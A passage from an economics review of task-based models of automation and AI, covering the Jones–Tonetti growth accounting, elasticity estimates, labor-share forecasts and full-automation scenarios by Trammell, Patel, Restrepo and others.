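The same model shows that treating automation as a change in workers' productivity can greatly misstate its effect on wages. Suppose a technology raises total factor productivity by 1 percent. If it does so by automating the work of people who did not finish high school, their wages fall by 22 percent and college graduates' wages rise by 8 percent. If it instead makes people who did not finish high school more productive in everything they do, both groups' wages rise by about 2 percent.

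One of the two puzzles Acemoglu and colleagues point out is the "missing technology puzzle." The workforce became much more educated after 1980, which should have lowered the relative pay of educated workers. Their relative pay rose instead, so demand for them must have grown by far more than wages alone suggest. Automation explains only 14.5 percent of that shift in demand and new tasks explain 2.1 percent, while about 82 percent remains unexplained. The high percentages above therefore refer to changes in wages, after supply and demand have partly offset each other.

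The "incidence puzzle" is that the measured effects are larger than the model allows. With λ at 0.5 and a labor supply elasticity of 0.5, a 10 percent fall in demand for a group should lower its wages by at most 10 percent and its hours by at most 5 percent. The regression estimates center on falls of about 12.5 percent in wages and 14 percent in hours. Acemoglu and colleagues suspect that both puzzles come from assuming competitive labor markets. If some workers earned more than they could elsewhere, for instance, automation could eliminate that premium as well as their tasks.

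### How much growth came from automation

In a preliminary draft from March 2026, Jones and Tonetti use the task model to account for American productivity growth since 1950. They cite a σ of 0.3 from the meta-analysis by Gechert and colleagues and, because a measured σ is an upper bound on λ, set λ to 0.3. That value allows for task reassignment if σ is 0.5 to 0.7, as in manufacturing, but not if σ is 0.3.

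They find further support for a low λ in computers' share of income in private business. That share rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 percent, although computing power grew enormously. The price of computing fell by more than its use increased, as one would expect if computers' tasks are poor substitutes for other tasks. The share fell even though computers were also taking on new work, which should have raised it.

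Under the ordinary CES function, output per hour and the labor share imply that labor-augmenting productivity grew by 2.3 percent a year between 1950 and 2023. Total factor productivity grew by only 1.2 percent, so capital-augmenting productivity must have fallen by 1.0 percent a year. Young had found the same decline with different data. In the task model, this decline does not mean that machines got steadily worse, as a literal reading would suggest. Automation spreads the capital stock over more tasks, which looks like worse capital, and concentrates workers on fewer tasks, which looks like better labor.

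To separate improvements in machines from additional automation, Jones and Tonetti estimate that 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks were automated each year. With λ at 0.3, the concentration of workers on fewer tasks accounts for 1.7/(1 − 0.3), or about 2.4 points, of labor's annual productivity growth. That is all of the growth, and it leaves about −0.1 percent a year for people's improvement at their tasks and all other sources. Machines improved at least 3.6 points a year faster than people did. The calculation assumes that newly automated tasks used at least as much labor as the average task still done by people.

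They then ask what would have happened if automation had stopped in 1950 while machines kept improving at the tasks they already did. Because λ is low, those tasks would have become cheap and unimportant, and capital's share of income would have fallen almost to zero instead of reaching 42 percent. At least 87 percent of productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 would not have occurred. The exercise holds the pace of improvement fixed, although inventors would surely have done different work if automation had stopped.

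The figure also depends on what one counts as automation. When a firm switches a borderline task from a worker to a machine, the two cost the same, so the switch itself adds nothing to productivity. The gain comes later, as the machine improves. Jones and Tonetti say that automation's contribution is zero if one counts only the switch, and 87 percent if one counts the later improvement.

The weakest part of the calculation is the estimate of how fast tasks were automated, which Jones and Tonetti call a "heroic measurement". They asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list tasks that each sector has needed since 1950 and that people could in principle do, then to estimate how far each was automated at intervals of about a decade. They averaged the answers, weighting every task equally. The method costs little and is easy to repeat, and the instructions are public, but Jones and Tonetti have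 not yet published standard errors or a comparison with human coders. They also told the tool not to neglect tasks that are now fully mechanized, which may tilt the list toward automation, and their instructions for motor vehicles refer to the fraction of farms that have automated each task.

Small errors here would matter a great deal, as their own checks for private business show:

| Assumptions | Machines' improvement over people's, points a year | Growth lost if automation had stopped in 1950 |
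|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.1 | at least 2.2 | at least 57% |
| λ = 0.3 | at least 3.6 | at least 87% |
| λ = 0.5 | at least 6.2 | at least 134% |
| λ = 0.3, tasks moving half as fast | at least 0.1 | not given |

If the tool overstated the pace of automation by a factor of two, the evidence that machines improved much faster than people would nearly disappear. At λ = 0.5, the value Acemoglu and colleagues use, productivity would have fallen without new automation. The main estimates have also changed between drafts. A February summary by Markus' Academy, *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), put automation's part in past growth at "around half". The abstract that Jones and Tonetti circulated that month gave machines an advantage of at least 5 points a year across sectors, compared with 3 in the March draft, though the definitions differ slightly. The 1.0 percent annual fall in capital-augmenting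 productivity is more reliable, since it comes from official statistics and hardly depends on λ or the AI tool.

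## What forecasting models imply for AI, wages and the labor share

Suppose machines do 42 percent of an economy's tasks and labor receives 65 percent of its income. Let λ be 0.5, let K/L be 1, and let machines and people be equally productive at the tasks each can do. Now suppose AI doubles the effective capital stock. In the task model's share formula, labor's new share depends heavily on how many more tasks machines take over.

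| Tasks done by machines afterwards | Labor share | Output | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42% (no new automation) | 79% | +21% | +47% |
| 51% | 65% | +38% | +38% |
| 60% | 47% | +51% | +9% |

The elasticity is the same in every row, so forecasting the labor share also requires a projection of how automation will progress. In the last row, labor's share of income falls by 18 percentage points, but wages rise by 9 percent. Wages would fall below their starting level only if machines did more than about 62 percent of tasks.

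Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, prove a general version of this. In a competitive economy with constant returns to scale, wages peak at a labor share that depends only on the capital–labor ratio. While the labor share is above that level, more automation raises wages. In the example, the peak comes at a labor share of about 79 percent once effective capital has doubled, so each further step of automation in the table lowers wages. If effective capital grew tenfold, the peak would be at about 65 percent, and workers would gain from much more automation.

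The effect on wages also depends on the supply of capital, as in the earlier Cobb–Douglas example. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* applies a task model to the European Union and assumes that machines take over another 5 percent of tasks in the market sector and 2.5 percent in public services. In the model, labor's share falls in both sectors, but wages rise if firms can rent more capital at an unchanged price and fall if the capital stock is fixed.

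### How much work AI takes over

The best-known early forecasts differ greatly. Jones and Tonetti cite two from 2024. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, Acemoglu estimated that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth over the next decade. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his empirical choices and estimated 0.7 points a year.

For modest amounts of automation, the productivity gain is roughly the automated tasks' share of costs multiplied by the percentage saved on those tasks. If AI took over tasks worth 5 percent of costs in ten years and saved 20 percent on each, productivity would rise by 1 percent, or 0.1 points a year. At the same saving, a gain of 0.7 points a year would require AI to take over tasks worth 35 percent of costs. Neither σ nor λ enters this calculation, so a better estimate of the elasticity would do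 little to settle the disagreement.

AI capabilities have changed a great deal since 2024. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. The best agent scored 2.5 percent when *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) introduced the measure. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2. A ten-year forecast that fixed its set of automatable tasks based on 2024 models therefore uses an outdated set, although slow adoption could still keep the productivity gain small.

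Using 41.3 percent as the new value of I in a task model would be a mistake. Remote freelance projects are a small and unusual part of the economy. The index also counts projects, whereas the model weights tasks by what firms spend on them. And a success rate leaves out the cost of identifying which projects succeeded.

Suppose a freelancer charges $1,000 for a project, and the client cannot tell beforehand which AI attempts will work. The client tries AI on every project, checks the results, and hires a freelancer for the 58.7 percent where the AI fails. The client saves money only if trying and checking cost less than $413 per project. If they cost $300, the client saves 11 percent while freelancers lose 41 percent of their work. This outcome is close to what Acemoglu and Restrepo mean by so-so automation.

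People also use AI for fewer tasks than it could help with. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, combine a standard American list of occupational tasks with ratings of what AI could help with and records of what people ask Anthropic's Claude to do. AI could substantially speed up 44 percent of the tasks but appears in the usage records for only 13 percent. Both figures rest on data from 2025 or earlier and are surely higher now, so the gap between them is more useful to forecasters than the levels.

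### Growth with weak links

Jones and Tonetti simulate what happens when AI automates research as well as production. In their model, new ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output funds more ideas. They keep λ at 0.3, so the tasks that machines still do badly, which they call weak links, hold back everything else.

A simpler calculation in the same paper shows how much λ matters for output. Make machines infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of GDP, and leave the output of all other tasks unchanged. GDP is then multiplied by

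(1/(1−s))^(λ/(1−λ))

If cognitive work worth a third of GDP becomes free in this way, GDP rises by less than a fifth at λ = 0.3 and by half at λ = 0.5. It more than triples at λ = 0.75, and the gain is infinite at λ = 1. The lower figures are probably underestimates, because the calculation leaves out what the displaced cognitive workers would produce in other tasks.

In the full simulation, if AI continues the pattern of the private business sector since 1950, growth rises slowly from 2 percent a year to 2.5 percent by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is only 13 percent above its old trend. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer sector, growth starts at 4.2 percent and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income then becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always require people.

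The income shares depend on those last few tasks. Jones and Tonetti run each simulation in three versions, all with λ at 0.3:

- if machines eventually do every task, capital's share goes to 100 percent;
- if people must always do 3 percent of tasks, it goes to zero;
- if the human fraction keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, it settles at around 36 percent.

When AI follows the historical pattern, growth is nearly identical in all three versions for 75 years, so economists could not tell from decades of growth data which one applies. The version where people keep 3 percent of tasks has the highest labor share, with workers ending up with almost all income, but it is not the best for wages. Wages in that version grow only as fast as people improve at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5 percent a year.

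In the historical simulation, the economy automates 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year, a rate taken from the ChatGPT survey of tasks. By an approximate formula in the paper, growth would eventually explode if that rate were about 1.75 percent. The acceleration would still take many decades, so this hardly affects the forecast for 2075, but it makes the model unreliable for the very long run.

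### If machines can do everything

Trammell and Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (December 2025), assume full automation and ask who would own the proceeds. They agree with most economists that capital and labor have been complements. In addition to the low estimates of σ, they point out that inventors mostly try to save labor, which suggests that labor is the scarce input. They add that if capital could already do without labor, better technology should have made growth accelerate, but growth in the leading economies has been roughly steady.

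Once robots can do all the work, more robots no longer require more workers. Returns on robots then hold up as their number grows, and capital's share of income approaches one. The capital–labor elasticity, σ, moves from below one to above one because the set of automatable tasks has changed. Past estimates of σ could be accurate and still not help predict this change.

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that substitution may become easy but doubts that labor's share would go to zero. If σ is above one but finite, the share approaches zero only if capital grows without limit relative to labor. People will keep adding capital only while its return covers depreciation and compensates them for waiting. Albrecht puts that compensation at 3 to 5 percent a year. Fast progress makes AI hardware obsolete quickly, so depreciation could be 30 percent and the required return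 about 33 percent. If the return dropped below that, people would stop adding capital, perhaps with capital's share at 70 or 80 percent.

Obsolescence is a weaker barrier than this suggests, because machines lose value when new ones offer more for the same money. Luduvice and Pinheiro (2026) estimate in *AI-Augmented Capital-Skill Complementarity* that the quality-adjusted price of AI hardware fell by about 27 percent a year from 2013 to 2024. At that pace, a fixed budget buys about 37 percent more computing power each year, so effective capital can keep growing even if the money value of the capital stock does not. Albrecht's other doubt, that land or some other input may eventually run short, seems stronger.

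Albrecht also objects to the global progressive tax on capital that Trammell and Patel favor. If savers require a given after-tax return, the tax makes them save less, and the smaller capital stock lowers wages. This objection matters most during the transition, while people still earn much of their income from work.

What would workers earn at the end of it? Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as knowing how to do all economically valuable work with computers, and lets computing power grow without limit. He separates bottleneck work, such as producing energy, which must expand if the economy is to keep growing, from supplementary work, such as crafts or hospitality. The economy eventually automates all bottleneck work but may leave some supplementary work to people. In the simplest case, where all work is a bottleneck, output becomes

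Y = A × (Q + H)

where Q is the economy's computing power, H is the computing power needed to reproduce what people do, and A is output per unit of computing power. Computers and people are now perfect substitutes, whatever the elasticity was before. Albrecht treats labor as worthless in that situation, but in Restrepo's model a worker still earns the value of the computing power that a replacement would use up. Labor's share is H/(Q + H), and it goes to zero only as Q outgrows H.

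Under this formula, labor's share could take a while to fall to one half. Restrepo cites estimates of 10^21 operations per second for the world's computers and 10^16 to 10^18 for a human brain. With eight billion people, computing capacity would have to grow at least 80,000-fold before labor's share reached one half. It would get there sooner if software needed less computing power than a brain. At the long-run ceiling he cites, 10^54 operations per second, labor's share would be negligible.

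Total wages nevertheless end up at least as high as before AGI if computing power and human skill are the only scarce inputs. To prove this, Restrepo imagines some workers setting up a zone without AGI and producing as they used to. A competitive economy cannot pay workers as a group less than they would produce there. The proof fails if production also needs land or energy, because the zone would have to compete with the AGI economy for them. Individual workers can lose in either case. If computing power is plentiful and only software limits automation, a worker's wage drops suddenly when software becomes able to do the last task that required that worker's skill.

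A taste for human company might keep labor's share up even then. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), an essay for that research group, Trammell illustrates this with consumers whose well-being is

u = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

where K is machine-made goods and L is human-made ones, such as concerts. Machine-made goods can provide ten times as much well-being, but people eventually have enough of them. With L fixed at one, labor's share of spending is 9 percent when K is one, 52 percent when K is five and 99 percent when K is ten. The elasticity of substitution between the two goods, measured by changing K alone, falls from 1 to 0.1 over the same range. An estimate made early on would have missed the whole development.

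Trammell doubts that it will happen. The example keeps the list of goods fixed, but people invent new ones. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have predicted that people would tire of horses, cheese and yurts and spend everything on songs, but cars and smartphones came along. The original Coca-Cola's share of the American soda market has fallen from over 50 percent in 1940 to under 20 percent as companies brought out alternatives. Human-made goods also take time to enjoy, and better machine-made entertainment gives people more reason to spend that time on something else. Trammell concludes that the taste for human work will probably slow the fall in labor's share without reversing it, though he grants that people still prefer to watch humans play chess. He expects wage levels to rise in the most straightforward models of full automation, but thinks they could also fall to zero.

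### The case for a single elasticity

An aggregate CES function may still be usable for shorter horizons, and Demirer and colleagues show how one can arise from detailed decisions about tasks. In their model, each firm uses inputs in fixed proportions, so all substitution comes from differences in how effectively firms can use AI. When the labor that checks AI's output becomes cheaper, AI becomes worthwhile for more firms, and total demand shifts toward that kind of labor. If the differences between firms follow a particular distribution, their combined output is a CES function of capital, manual labor and checking labor.

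Demirer and colleagues assume an elasticity below one, and their derivation works for any such value. They also assume that capital is equally productive in all firms and that all firms organize work in the same way. The weights in the function reflect the AI strategy and job design firms have chosen, so the weights change when firms reorganize.

Demirer and colleagues' own account of how firms use AI suggests that this could happen abruptly. A worker can let AI run through a chain of several steps and check only the final result. Suppose a job has ten steps that each take an hour by hand, and each attempt at a chain takes three hours of a worker's time, regardless of the chain's length. If AI gets each step right 85 percent of the time, failures are so common that the firm does best to keep all ten steps manual. At 90 percent, it does best to hand over all ten, and the expected time drops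 from 10 hours to 8.6. A small gain in reliability therefore shifts all ten steps to AI, and a forecaster with only aggregate data could not have predicted the shift. Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that one cannot infer from such data how firms arrange their work.

Luduvice and Pinheiro, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, estimate an aggregate production function directly. The function combines skilled labor with equipment, then adds AI capital, and then less skilled labor. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.89 between AI capital and the combination of skilled labor and equipment, which makes the two mild complements. The estimate holds fixed how the inputs are grouped and how much weight each has. AI's weight within the skilled part of production is only 2.4 percent. Because data on AI hardware cover few years, they use computers and peripherals as a stand-in,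 so the 0.89 largely describes how firms have used ordinary computing equipment.

In Luduvice and Pinheiro's model, halving the price of AI capital leads firms to hold 89 percent more of it, raises output by 1 percent, and slightly raises skilled workers' wages relative to others'. A fixed elasticity suits this case because AI gets cheaper while its role in production stays the same. Doubling AI's weight in the production function instead lowers output by 1.9 percent. Luduvice and Pinheiro suggest that the higher weight could represent AI performing more tasks, but in a competitive task model firms hand over a task only if doing so cuts costs, so having that option could not reduce output. Output falls in their model because the higher weight makes production rely on AI capital that the economy does not yet have.

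A forecast can also let the elasticity change over time. *AI and Scale* (2026) does this for computer vision, where a firm pays a fixed cost to train a system and a further cost each time it uses one. The fixed cost favors large firms, as in Hubmer and Restrepo's model, and scale accounts for about 63 percent of the differences between tasks in AI's advantage over people. The model projects that firms with 60 percent of employment will have adopted the technology by 2035. As adoption spreads, the elasticity between labor and AI falls from above one to below one, so the labor share first declines and then recovers. Trammell and Patel expect σ to rise instead, but they are describing machines that can do all work, while computer vision covers a small part of it.
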